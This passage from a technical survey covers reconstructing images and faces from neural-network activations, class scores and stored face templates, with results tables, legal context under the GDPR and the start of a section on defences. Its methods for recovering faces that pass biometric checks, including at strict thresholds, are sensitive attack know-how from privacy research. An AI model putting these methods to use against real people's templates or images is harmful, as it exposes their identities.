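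The number of activations does not on its own determine how much an attacker can recover. If it did, an attacker could recover everything from the transformer at any depth and would lose detail only in ResNet-50's last stage. In experiments, reconstructions from most transformers get worse with depth even though the number of activations stays the same, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders made close copies of photographs from only 9,216 numbers.

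### What the count leaves out

A layer can lose information even when it has more outputs than inputs. Let x be a pixel's brightness relative to the average, so that it can be negative, and suppose that a layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x). If x is 3, the outputs are 3 and 6, and x is easy to recover. If x is −1 or −4, both outputs are zero in either case, so x can't be recovered. If the layer instead uses opposite filters and computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), it is invertible, because subtracting the second output from the first always gives x.

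In deep layers, most activations can be zero. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that in the 16-layer version of VGGNet, about 70% of activations were non-zero after the second convolution but only 7.3% after the last. The last convolution outputs 100,352 numbers for a 224-by-224-pixel image, so about 7,300 of them are non-zero. The zeros still give an attacker some information, as the on-off patterns in AlexNet's fc6 showed, but each one reveals only that a weighted sum was not positive. Max-pooling over 2 by 2 windows then keeps one number in four.

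Having few activations limits recovery less than it might, because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and edges tend to continue. A network trained to reconstruct photographs can use these regularities, as the autoencoders did, but training a classifier does not reward this.

### A classifier that discards nothing until the end

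A classifier doesn't have to lose information on the way to a label. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one whose layers are all invertible up to the final step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b))

where F is a small stack of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. Going backwards only requires a subtraction:

(c, d) → (d − F(c), c)

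If F squares its input, for example, the pair (3, 5) becomes (5, 28), and subtracting 25 from 28 recovers the 3. F need not be invertible, because the block passes b (here 5) on unchanged and the inverse can compute F(b) again. Other networks shrink the grid by pooling, but i-RevNet does it by moving the pixels of each 2 by 2 square into four separate channels, which keeps every number.

One version of i-RevNet represents an image with exactly 150,528 numbers through 300 layers. It has 29 million weights and a top-1 error of 26.7% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 with 26 million. A wider version, with 181 million weights, matches the ResNet-50's error. The network loses information only at the end, when it averages its activations over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the class scores. The inverse recovers ImageNet photographs from the activations before that step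 with a relative error of about 3 in a million. It does almost as well on pure noise, so it doesn't depend on any image prior.

Even so, recovering an image from this network by search would be difficult. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly its final activations respond to small changes in an image. Of the 150,528 independent directions in which a typical image can change, 1,000 account for 80% of the total squared response and 10,000 for 97%. The typical response in the strongest 1,000 directions is therefore about 60 times that in the weakest 140,000. The responses in the weak directions give a search almost no guidance, and a little noise in the activations could hide them altogether. An attacker who knows the weights can use the explicit inverse instead, but it is also very sensitive to small errors in the activations.

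### When a convolutional layer is provably invertible

Gilbert and colleagues proved a bound on the reconstruction error for a single convolutional layer with pooling. Let W be the matrix that applies every filter at every position, so Wx is the layer's output for the image x. The theorem assumes that the image is itself a combination of a few filters,

x = Wᵀz

where the code z has at most k non-zero entries and no more than one for each filter. It also assumes that the ReLU does no harm, because the filters come in opposite pairs like those in the two-output example. Pooling, written M, keeps the largest response of each filter. The reconstruction is simply

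x̂ = Wᵀ M(Wx, k)

The last assumption is that Wᵀ nearly preserves the length of every code with the permitted pattern, and of every combination of two such codes:

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

If δ is below 1, two different codes cannot produce the same image, because their difference would then have length zero. With the same δ throughout, the bound is

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ 5δ / (1 − δ) · √((1 + δ) / (1 − δ))

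For δ = 0.05, this guarantees an error of at most 28%. At δ = 0.15, the limit is above 100%, so even an all-black image would meet it.

Random filters satisfy the length condition with probability at least 1 − ε if

Mℓ² / D ≥ (C / δ²) · (k(log K + log n) − log ε)

In this formula, M is the number of input channels, ℓ the filter length, D the length of the input, K the number of filters, n the number of positions each filter covers, and C a constant. The condition is easier to meet with long filters and many channels, and harder to meet when the code has many non-zero entries. Halving δ requires a left-hand side four times as large.

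Gilbert and colleagues justify using random filters partly by how well such filters perform. On CIFAR-10, a three-layer network with random filters classified 74.8% of images correctly, compared with 89.3% for learned filters. But VGGNet's learned filters resemble one another much more than random ones do, which conflicts with the theory. The length condition still held to within about 5% in the one layer Gilbert and colleagues examined closely.

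When Gilbert and colleagues used this method to reconstruct the activations of VGGNet's first four pooling layers, the errors were between 90% and 105%, while a vector of zeros would have an error of 100%. The recovered images looked better, but the decoder that produced them also received the pooling switches, which record where in each window the maximum was. With the switches, it could produce rough shapes even from random activations. An attacker in split inference usually sees only the pooled values. The theorem helps explain why one wide layer can be easy to invert, but it explains little about deep layers.

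*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) gives a lower limit on an attacker's error when the activations are noisy. The limit comes from Fisher information, which measures how strongly a noisy output depends on the input. If an activation is wx plus random noise with standard deviation s, its Fisher information about x is w²/s². An unbiased attack, one whose reconstructions equal the original on average over the noise, then has an expected squared error of at least s²/w². With w = 2 and s = 0.1, the typical error is at least 0.05. An image prior biases an attack towards natural-looking pictures, so most of the attacks described so far could do better than this limit.

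### Four depths of ResNet-50

Ren and colleagues ran FIA-Flow on the third block of each stage of ResNet-50. The table's last column gives the percentage of reconstructions in which a language model recognised the same main object as in the original. The counts are for a 224-by-224-pixel image, but their proportions are the same at other sizes.

| Stage | Count of numbers | PSNR (dB) | Correct label | Same main object |
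|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 802,816 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 401,408 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 200,704 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 100,352 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The number of activations halves from each stage to the next, but squared pixel error grows unevenly. It rises by 9% from stage 1 to stage 2, roughly doubles by stage 3, and then quadruples by stage 4. At stage 3, much of the fine detail is lost even though the activations still outnumber the pixels, but the object is nearly always as recognisable as before.

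The large drop at the end is probably due more to the extra processing before the last measurement than to the count falling below the number of pixels, which happens at the same point. The six blocks of ResNet-50's third stage separate the last two measurements, compared with three blocks between the first two. The activations in the final blocks also serve the classification most directly.

The choice of attack can offset a large difference in depth. FIA-Flow's reconstructions from stage 3 received the correct label more often (69.8%) than the self-guided deep image prior's reconstructions from stage 1 (65.2%).

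Images recovered from deep layers have similar pixel accuracy across architectures. Ren and colleagues obtained a PSNR of 20.6 decibels from AlexNet's last convolution, 20.9 from a late layer of the object detector YOLO11n and 20.1 from the last block of DINOv2. The share of correct labels varied much more and was highest for DINOv2, although it had the lowest PSNR of the four networks.

### Classifiers that resist adversarial examples

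An adversarial example is a picture with a change too small for people to notice that nevertheless makes a classifier give the wrong label. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by finding the most harmful small change δ to each training image x and adjusting the weights θ so that the network still gives the right label y:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

L is the usual classification loss, and ε is the size of the largest change allowed.

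Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarial training makes a network much easier to invert. They trained ResNet-50 with and without it and inverted the activations of the layer before the class scores. Their search used no image prior and started from an unrelated photograph. With the ordinary network, the search matched the target activations closely, but the resulting image often still looked like the starting photograph. With the robust network, the result resembled the target image in its main features, whatever the starting photograph.

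A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation equals a + 50b, where a is the brightness of an object and b is the strength of a texture too faint to see. To raise the activation by 5, a gradient search raises b by 0.1 and a by only 0.002, so the object hardly changes. Adversarial training discourages the large weight on b, because an attacker could exploit it in the same way. If that weight falls from 50 to 0.1, the search raises a by 4.95 to get the same increase, and the object becomes visibly brighter.

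Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues fits this explanation. They limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. The ordinary network's activations came close to the target within a short distance, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training.

This does not settle whether robust activations contain more of the image or only give a search better gradients. Instead of searching, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained inverse networks for both ordinary and robust classifiers. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the ordinary classifier first, then the figure for the robust one.

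| Classifier and loss for the inverse | Accuracy of the classifier | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pixel error only | 53.7% / 39.8% | 17.6 / 19.9 | 0.624 / 0.596 |
| AlexNet, pixel, activation and adversarial terms | 53.7% / 39.8% | 15.1 / 17.2 | 0.547 / 0.567 |
| VGG-16, pixel and activation terms | 65.0% / 48.7% | 18.4 / 21.1 | 0.327 / 0.225 |
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, pixel and activation terms | 93.8% / 89.4% | 17.4 / 22.1 | 0.255 / 0.232 |

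The first row is the cleanest test because its inverse was trained only on pixel error, which doesn't use the classifier's gradients, and it still gained 2.3 decibels. The only result that got worse was AlexNet's LPIPS with all three loss terms.

More robust training does not always improve reconstruction. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues raised ε from 0.5 to 4 in AlexNet's training, PSNR rose from 14.4 to 15.6 decibels, but SSIM peaked at 0.30 for ε = 2 and then fell to 0.25. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped from 49.9% to 36.3% over the same range. The inversion method also affects the result. DeePSiM, with a generator almost three times as large, got better SSIM and LPIPS scores from an ordinary AlexNet than Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' full method got from the robust one.

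Later work by Teterwak and colleagues supports the main finding. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images and judged the one from the robust ResNet-152 closer to the original than the ordinary network's in 76.5% of cases. The LPIPS was 0.314 for the robust network and 0.376 for the ordinary one. The robust network's scores also gave much better reconstructions of images unlike its training data, such as handwritten digits. Because the generator never receives gradients from the classifier, better gradients cannot be the whole explanation for the robust network's advantage.

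In the same study, architecture mattered much less than robust training. The four people preferred reconstructions from the ordinary ResNet-152 to those from Inception-V3 in 52.7% of 256 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to show a real preference. Teterwak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ResNet keeps more visual detail, and its slightly better LPIPS (0.376 against 0.388) is consistent with that.

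*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) offers indirect support from newer networks. Its main test used people's judgments of which of two pictures was more like a third. Distances between the activations of a convolutional CLIP matched those judgments in 87.2% of cases, and in 92.3% after adversarial training. For DINO, the figure rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%. If similar activations more reliably mean similar-looking pictures, searching for an image with matching activations should also produce a better likeness. However, the test did not involve recovering images.

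Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from noise and searched for images with nearly the same activations as a photograph, then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. People did little better than chance on images matched to late stages of ordinary networks, although the networks still gave these images the original label. Targeted changes to training or architecture made the images easier to recognise, but in every network they tested, people still recognised the late-stage images much less often than real photographs. Networks that were more resistant to adversarial examples did not always produce more recognisable images. The study used no image prior, so an attacker with a good image generator could recover more than the participants saw.

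Adversarial training protects a split classifier's labels against manipulated images, but it can make input images easier to recover from the activations. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues mention this as a potential security problem.

### Transformers with shuffled tokens

ViT-B/16 divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values and its token has 768 numbers, so the patch tokens together hold as many numbers as the image. The network adds a learned position code to each token, and its 12 blocks then update the tokens without changing how many there are.

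The image does not stay intact even though the number of tokens is constant. Leggio and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional decoder for each of 11 possible splits. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.89 after the second block but averaged only 0.700 over all splits. Shuffling the tokens reduced the average to 0.246, because such a decoder relies on the tokens being in a fixed order, starting with the top left corner.

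Like Lei and colleagues before them, Leggio and colleagues use the traces of position that remain in the tokens. Their Spatially Aligned Reconstruction Attack (SARA) has three steps:

1. A small transformer estimates, for every token, the probability of each of the 196 positions. SARA puts the token in its most probable place. If two tokens claim the same place, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for example, it keeps the first and drops the second.
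2. A masked autoencoder fills the empty places. It has learned to predict missing tokens from the rest by practising on complete sets with some tokens hidden.
3. A convolutional decoder turns the full grid into an image.

SARA uses a separate network for each step and needs a new set for every split. Leggio and colleagues trained these networks on a quarter of ImageNet's training photographs and tested the attack on the full validation set. The attacker doesn't need to know how the device shuffled a particular image's tokens, but does need unshuffled activations, because training the position predictor requires tokens whose true positions are known. If the device uses a public network, the attacker can get these activations by running a downloaded copy.

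When shuffling was the only defence, SARA reconstructed images about as well as the ordinary decoder did from unshuffled tokens, at several depths. Shuffling had worked against the ordinary decoder only because that decoder relies on token order. SARA depends on traces of position in the tokens, which the defence proposed by Leggio and colleagues is designed to weaken.

Leggio and colleagues also attacked MAE-B/16, which has the same architecture but learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images instead of predicting labels. After this training, they adapted only its last block and classification layer to ImageNet's classes, leaving the blocks they inverted unchanged. Reconstruction quality stayed nearly constant with depth, whereas it fell in the network trained on labels. Both networks have the same number of blocks and tokens, so depth alone cannot explain the loss. It depends on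 the task the blocks have learned. Results from the AlexNet autoencoders had pointed to the same conclusion, but here both networks also work as classifiers.

### Transformers with missing tokens

A device can also drop tokens at random or merge similar ones, mainly to save computation and bandwidth. If it removes r tokens after every block, then 196 − kr are left after block k. Leggio and colleagues chose r separately for each split, with a score that combines the share of accuracy kept, U, and the relative loss in reconstruction quality, P:

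1 / (0.7/U + 0.3/P)

The weights favour accuracy because a private but inaccurate classifier is of little use. With random dropping, the best setting at the fourth block of ViT-B/16 was r = 40, which leaves 36 of the 196 patch tokens. Accuracy stayed close to the full network's at all the chosen settings.

Removing tokens protected images better than shuffling did, but not reliably. For ViT-B/16, reconstruction quality fell moderately at most splits and substantially only at the later ones. For MAE-B/16, SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth, even though about three quarters or more of the patch tokens were missing at most of the settings. One likely reason is that the blocks exchange information between tokens, so a remaining token can contain information about its missing neighbours. The masked autoencoder also fills in missing content based on what photographs usually look like, and SSIM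 does not separate that content from what was recovered from the tokens.

The strongest protection in these tests is partly a result of how SARA works. At the tenth block of ViT-B/16, the best setting for merging was r = 20, which removes every patch token and leaves only the class token, a separate vector that the network uses to predict the label. SARA does not use the class token, so it had no tokens left to reconstruct the image from. Another attack might be able to use the class token, since Zhang and colleagues partly recovered images from CLIP's final output.

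The measures showed no clear difference between dropping and merging tokens. But they weight every part of the picture equally, so they would not show whether the missing tokens covered a face or a blank wall.

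## What the reconstructions show about privacy

A realistic reconstruction may not match the original, and even accurate details may be ones the attacker could have guessed. Suppose a camera films an office where 80% of the staff wear glasses. An attack that gets the glasses right in 80% of its reconstructions discloses nothing about them, because drawing glasses on everyone would be just as accurate. If the attack gets them right in 95%, it does disclose information, even if the images are blurry.

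FID measures whether pictures look real, and PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure whether they match the original. Measuring how much the activations disclose requires a different test, which compares the reconstructions with what the attacker could have guessed without the activations.

### The price of realism

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that the accuracy and realism of reconstructed images conflict. They studied the restoration of noisy, blurred or downsized images, but their proof applies whenever the input doesn't fully determine the original image, as is the case with activations from deep layers.

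They define realism as a property of a method's whole output. Let d be the total variation distance between the distribution of generated images and that of real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge sees one image that is equally likely to be real or generated, the best possible judge is right with probability

½ + ½ d

A method that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have a d of 0, and its images would be perfectly realistic but useless to an attacker.

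If the average error may be at most D, the best achievable realism is

P(D) = min d(real, generated)

where the minimum covers all methods that stay within that error. P(D) never rises as D grows, and its curve is convex. A method that is already very accurate must therefore give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy, and a method with very realistic images must give up a lot of accuracy for a little more realism. This holds for every measure of error, including distances between activations like those in LPIPS, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture a picture's content.

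For squared error, *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derives the exact curve, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) writes the other way round, as the smallest error D for a given realism P:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

P is the Wasserstein-2 distance from real images, the root-mean-square distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. D* is the error of the average image, and P* is how far such averages are from real images.

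Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the activations contain no information about it. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25 and a distance of 0.5 from the distribution of real pixel values. Guessing 0.25 or 0.75 at random halves the distance and raises the error only to 0.3125. Guessing 0 or 1 at random is perfectly realistic and has an error of 0.5, the doubling that Ohayon and colleagues describe. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. None of the three methods reveals anything about the pixel, however realistic its guesses are.

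### What the generative step adds

Ren and colleagues tested FIA-Flow on the last stage of ResNet-50, with and without its generative step. Without that step, the autoencoder decodes the alignment network's output directly. The table gives the results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Measure | Alignment only | With the generative step |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 20.36 | 20.31 |
| SSIM | 0.603 | 0.584 |
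| LPIPS | 0.643 | 0.397 |
| Correct label | 4.4% | 36.8% |
| Same main object | 6.3% | 18.0% |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.878 | 0.902 |

Pixel accuracy hardly changed, but the share of correct labels rose more than eightfold. The generative step works only from the alignment network's code, which also produced the blurry picture, so the sharp picture cannot contain more information about the photograph than that code does. The code must therefore have contained clues to the class, and ResNet-50 probably missed them in the blurry picture because it had learned from sharp photographs. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so a 36.8% share of correct labels reflects information about the class.

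PSNR barely changed, which suggests that the added detail is partly right and partly wrong. Entirely correct detail would have raised PSNR, and detail unrelated to the original would have lowered it. The attacker cannot tell from the picture which parts are right. ResNet-50 also mislabeled 63% of the sharp pictures. Some of these errors come from the classifier, which mislabels about a quarter of real photographs, but many of the pictures must convincingly show the wrong thing.

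An attacker may learn nothing new from a reconstruction that reveals only the correct class of object. In split inference, the server finishes the classification, so its operator learns the predicted class without any attack. Only an eavesdropper, who has the activations but not the rest of the network, learns something new from such a reconstruction.

A simple control would be to generate pictures from the class label alone and score them in the same way. These pictures could easily score better than the attack's reconstructions on label accuracy, as Neukirch and colleagues' comparison with pictures drawn from the class name suggests. On LPIPS, the reconstructions should score better if the activations reveal more than the class, and the size of the difference would indicate how much more. A second control, which needs no generator, would be to compare each reconstruction with its own original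 and with another photograph from the same class. If the reconstruction is no closer to its original, it has revealed little beyond the class.

### Language models as judges

The last two rows of the table use measures that Ren and colleagues designed to assess privacy from a human perspective. For the first, gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, describes both pictures and checks whether the main object is the same. For the second, BERTScore rates how similar the two descriptions are in meaning.

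The first measure depends heavily on how easy a picture is to describe. Extra generative steps roughly doubled the share of matching objects, although label accuracy hardly changed. Ren and colleagues interpret the higher scores as increased privacy exposure, but the longer process starts from the same code as the single step, so it cannot add information about the photograph. It can make the picture easier to recognise, which still helps an attacker who looks through the results by eye.

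Even poor reconstructions get a high BERTScore. Those from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.860 at the last stage of ResNet-50, although none received the correct label. At the first stage, that search scored 0.903 with a label accuracy of 13.4%, while the deep image prior scored 0.905 with 61.0%. Descriptions of any two photographs share much of their wording, so these scores would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline score for two unrelated photographs.

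The measured leakage also depends on what the judge looks for. In a snapshot of a dog on a sofa, the private part may be the letter on the table behind it. A test that checks only for the main object would count a recognizable dog as a leak and miss a readable letter.

### Which photographs the tests use

Most tests on general scenes use photographs from ImageNet or MSCOCO, which were collected from the web. Stable Diffusion's training images also came from the web, so they may include some of the test photographs or near copies of them. The generator could then add correct details that the activations do not contain, which would make the attack look more revealing than it is. FIA-Flow's good results on MSCOCO show that it does not depend on ImageNet, but they do not rule out this overlap, as tests on new, unpublished photographs would.

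Average scores are a poor measure of the worst cases, particularly with samples as small as DRAG's 30 images. An attack that produces 99 blurry reconstructions and one legible bank statement will have an unremarkable average score.

The usual scores, PSNR and LPIPS, also barely change when a small but important detail is wrong, such as one digit on a number plate, because it takes up so little of the picture. A more direct test would run text recognition on the originals and the reconstructions and count the matching characters. Medical scans need their own tests because a generator trained mostly on everyday photographs might remove a lesion or add one.

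Faces are the best-studied sensitive content, and face recognition provides a measure of disclosure that does not depend on how good a picture looks.

### Faces from class scores

Some classifiers return scores only for the most likely classes, and people share such results, for example when an app rates their face. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) studied what an attacker can learn from these scores. The main target was a classifier that recognises 530 people from greyscale portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker can query the classifier but has neither its weights nor its training images, and instead trains an inverse network on CelebA portraits. Yang and colleagues excluded the 530 people from these portraits.

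To imitate a partial result, they kept the m largest scores and set the rest to zero. With m = 2, for example,

(0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0)

Yang and colleagues trained an inverse network on full lists of scores, and it returned meaningless images when given only a few scores. When they also truncated the training lists, the network produced recognisable faces at every setting they tried, from 10 scores to all 530. This supports the suspicion that Dosovitskiy and Brox's test with AlexNet's five largest scores understated how much a few scores reveal.

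Reconstructions from fewer scores showed more generic faces. For one photograph of a person from the side, the reconstructions from 10 and 50 scores showed the face from the front, and only the one from 100 scores showed it from the side.

When only one score is available, the attack becomes class-level model inversion. The inverse learns the features shared by strangers whom the classifier mistakes for a given person, and produces a typical face for that person. This face can serve as the label-only control. If a reconstruction from ten scores shares a feature with the original that the typical face lacks, the feature probably came from the scores. Yang and colleagues compared reconstructions from truncated scores by eye and ran no identity test, so the size of the difference between the ten-score and single-score reconstructions is unknown.

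A test on handwritten digits separates recovered from invented content more clearly. The classifier was trained on five of the ten digits and the inverse model on the other five. The inverse model still drew the classifier's digits fairly accurately. Since it had never seen those digits, it cannot have drawn them from memory, so the classifier's scores must have guided it.

Yang and colleagues also considered a dishonest developer who trains the classifier and the inverse together so that the scores retain more of the image. Joint training cut the average reconstruction loss on new portraits from 0.107 to 0.0085, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.8%. But adding CelebA portraits to the inverse's training set cut the loss to 0.0083 without any change to the classifier, so an attacker with enough outside faces has little reason to tamper with the classifier.

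### Stored face templates

Face recognition systems store a template of each enrolled person's face, typically a list of 128 or 512 numbers. When someone stands in front of the camera, the system computes a new template and accepts the person if the two templates are similar enough. The true accept rate is the share of attempts by the enrolled person that succeed, and the false accept rate is the share of attempts by other people that succeed.

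At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the system accepts a random stranger's face about once in 1,000 attempts, which is the success rate to expect from guessing. If it accepts reconstructed faces far more often, the attack has recovered some information about identity from the templates.

Systems cannot protect templates the way they protect passwords. A password is the same every time, so a system can store a scrambled version and check for an exact match. Two photographs of one person give slightly different templates, and ordinary encryption or hashing destroys the similarity between them. Mai and colleagues point out that the system must therefore decrypt the templates before comparing them.

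They assume the attacker has a leaked template and can run the recogniser on other faces, perhaps after buying the vendor's software. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) makes similar assumptions, and its attacker presents the reconstructed face to the same system or a different one.

Mai and colleagues inverted FaceNet templates of 128 numbers. The table gives true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.1%, for their best network in each column. Comparing a reconstruction with other photographs of the person tests identity better than comparing it with the original photograph, which it can match partly through pose or lighting. LFW contains press and web photographs, and FRGC contains posed frontal portraits.

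| Images | LFW, same photo | LFW, other photo | FRGC, same photo | FRGC, other photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Reconstructions | 95.2% | 58.1% | 73.8% | 38.4% |

A face reconstructed from 128 numbers was accepted as the original person in more than half of the comparisons with other LFW photographs of that person. The rates on FRGC were lower partly because the similarity threshold was higher. Different people look more alike in FRGC's uniform portraits, so keeping the false accept rate at 0.1% required a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.51 on LFW. At a false accept rate of 1%, the acceptance rates for other photographs rose to 87.4% on LFW and 89.4% on FRGC.

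An attacker can also use a template to identify someone whose name they do not know. Mai and colleagues searched for each reconstructed face in a gallery of 994 photographs. When the gallery contained a different photograph of the person, the best match was the right person 92.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for real photographs.

### Who judges the match

The recogniser that guided a reconstruction can match it to the right person even when other recognisers or people would not. Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, therefore used two recognisers to evaluate reconstructions. Their own attack is a diffusion model whose noise predictor receives the template at every step. They trained it on 69,000 portraits and their templates, without gradients from the recogniser.

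The researchers took standard sets of photograph pairs, replaced one photograph in each matching pair with its reconstruction, and measured how many pairs the judges classified correctly. In one of these sets, AgeDB-30, the two photographs of a person were taken 30 years apart.

| Images in the matching pairs | LFW, ArcFace | LFW, FaceNet | AgeDB-30, ArcFace | AgeDB-30, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
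| Real photographs | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| StyleGAN search, guided by FaceNet | 82.4% | 95.5% | 72.7% | 85.2% |
| Gaussian sampling, guided by ArcFace | 89.1% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 63.4% |
| Kansy and colleagues, FaceNet templates | 97.7% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Kansy and colleagues, InsightFace templates | 99.2% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 79.2% |

Both older searches scored much better when evaluated with the same recogniser that had guided them. The diffusion model's scores depend less on which recogniser is used for evaluation, which is good evidence that its faces resemble the person.

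These percentages look higher than Mai and colleagues' partly because they also count pairs that show two different people. Those pairs make up half the total and contain no reconstructions. If a judge classified all of them correctly, an overall accuracy of 79.2% would mean that only 58% of the reconstructions matched.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* tests every reconstruction with a recogniser other than the one under attack. It sets the threshold where false accepts and false rejections are equally common, a cosine similarity of about 0.11 for both recognisers used for this test. A success rate at that threshold is hard to interpret without the false accept rate.

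Kansy and colleagues' model can also help to separate what the template contains from what the generator invents. The random starting noise determines most of the background, lighting, pose and expression, so these vary between images from one template, while the facial features stay similar. But stability alone does not prove that a feature came from the template. The model computes its noise estimate as

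ε̂ = ε(x, 0) + s · [ε(x, y) − ε(x, 0)]

where x is the noisy image, y is the template, and a list of zeros stands for no template. Raising the guidance scale s from 1 to 3 brought the faces closer to the right identity, but it also made their backgrounds and expressions more alike. The template was the same throughout, so the extra uniformity came from the setting. The model can also add features typical of a group, such as make-up, and it loses small marks such as moles.

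### When the attacker does not know the recogniser

An attacker may not know which network produced a leaked template. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on LFW. For each of five recognisers, the researchers trained a mapping that converts templates into inputs for a StyleGAN3 face generator. Another network estimates which recogniser's templates the leaked one most resembles and weights the mappings accordingly. A final round of training adjusts all these parts together.

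The next table gives true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The four earlier attacks had trained only on ArcFace templates.

| Attack and templates | Same photo | Other photo |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier attacks, ArcFace | 98.8–100% | 62.8–98.4% |
| Shen and colleagues, ArcFace | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| Four earlier attacks, six unfamiliar recognisers | 0.04–0.19% | 0.01–0.88% |
| Shen and colleagues, six unfamiliar recognisers | 24.7–36.6% | 14.6–16.8% |

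Given unfamiliar templates, the earlier attacks produced faces that resembled the target about as much as a random stranger would. Three of these attacks use StyleGAN3, which generates a face from any input, so a detailed portrait may reveal nothing about the person the template came from.

This failure did not show up in pixel error, which Shen and colleagues also measured around the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. On templates from AdaFace, one of the unfamiliar recognisers, their attack had a higher error than an earlier attack called CLIP-FTI (0.052 compared with 0.039), but it matched the person 36.6% of the time, compared with 0.06% for CLIP-FTI.

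Shen and colleagues' success with unfamiliar recognisers is surprising, because separately trained networks have no reason to arrange their numbers in the same way, and each of the five mappings alone scored only about 0.1% on unfamiliar templates. They attribute the success to the way the mappings work together, but the result needs replication. An attacker who can query the recogniser doesn't need a method that works on unfamiliar ones, because an inverse built for that recogniser already works.

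### Stricter thresholds

Banks and border controls often use stricter thresholds than these tests. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier studies measured attack success at a false accept rate of one in 1,000, while the US standards institute NIST uses one in a million as a benchmark for high security.

Their attack starts without a template. The attacker submits 100 chosen faces to the system, uses the similarity scores to estimate the enrolled person's template, and inverts the estimate. At a false accept rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded against open-source recognisers in 33% to 89% of cases. Against Amazon's Rekognition service, it succeeded in 92.8% of cases on LFW at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

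Kim and colleagues also measured how much identity the inversion step loses. In a test of the earlier attack they built on, the average similarity to the target was 0.46 with a real inverse network and 0.53 with a perfect one. A loss of this size can decide whether the attack passes a strict threshold, though it matters little at a loose one. The black-box form of that earlier attack passed the one-in-a-million threshold only about 0.2% of the time.

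### Legal status

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. By that test, activations from which a server could easily recover a recognisable face are probably personal data, even if nobody runs the attack. Better attacks could therefore turn activations that a company already stores into personal data.

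The GDPR can protect a face template more strictly than the photograph it came from. Article 4 defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of a person's characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. Face templates can meet this definition, but ordinary photographs do not automatically count as biometric data. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Activations from an object detector would probably fall outside Article 9's prohibition as long as nobody uses them to identify people.

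In a 2012 opinion on biometric technologies, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, wrote that creating a template should be a one-way process, so that nobody can regenerate the raw biometric data. ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric information, similarly requires irreversibility. The unprotected FaceNet templates in Mai and colleagues' tests did not meet this requirement. As far as they knew in 2017, almost all vendors stored templates without this kind of protection, and some relied on secure hardware instead.

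## Defences and how well they hold

The server needs far less information to finish a classification than the activations of most layers contain. Defences try to remove the surplus without making the classifier less accurate. The simplest is to split the network later. Ren and colleagues found that images recovered from ResNet-50's last stage were much less recognisable than those from the earlier stages. A later split doesn't reduce accuracy, but the device has to run more of the network, and a split after the last stage leaves almost no computation for the server. Splitting later also gives little protection if the network learned by reconstructing images, as MAE-B/16 did.

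### Adding noise

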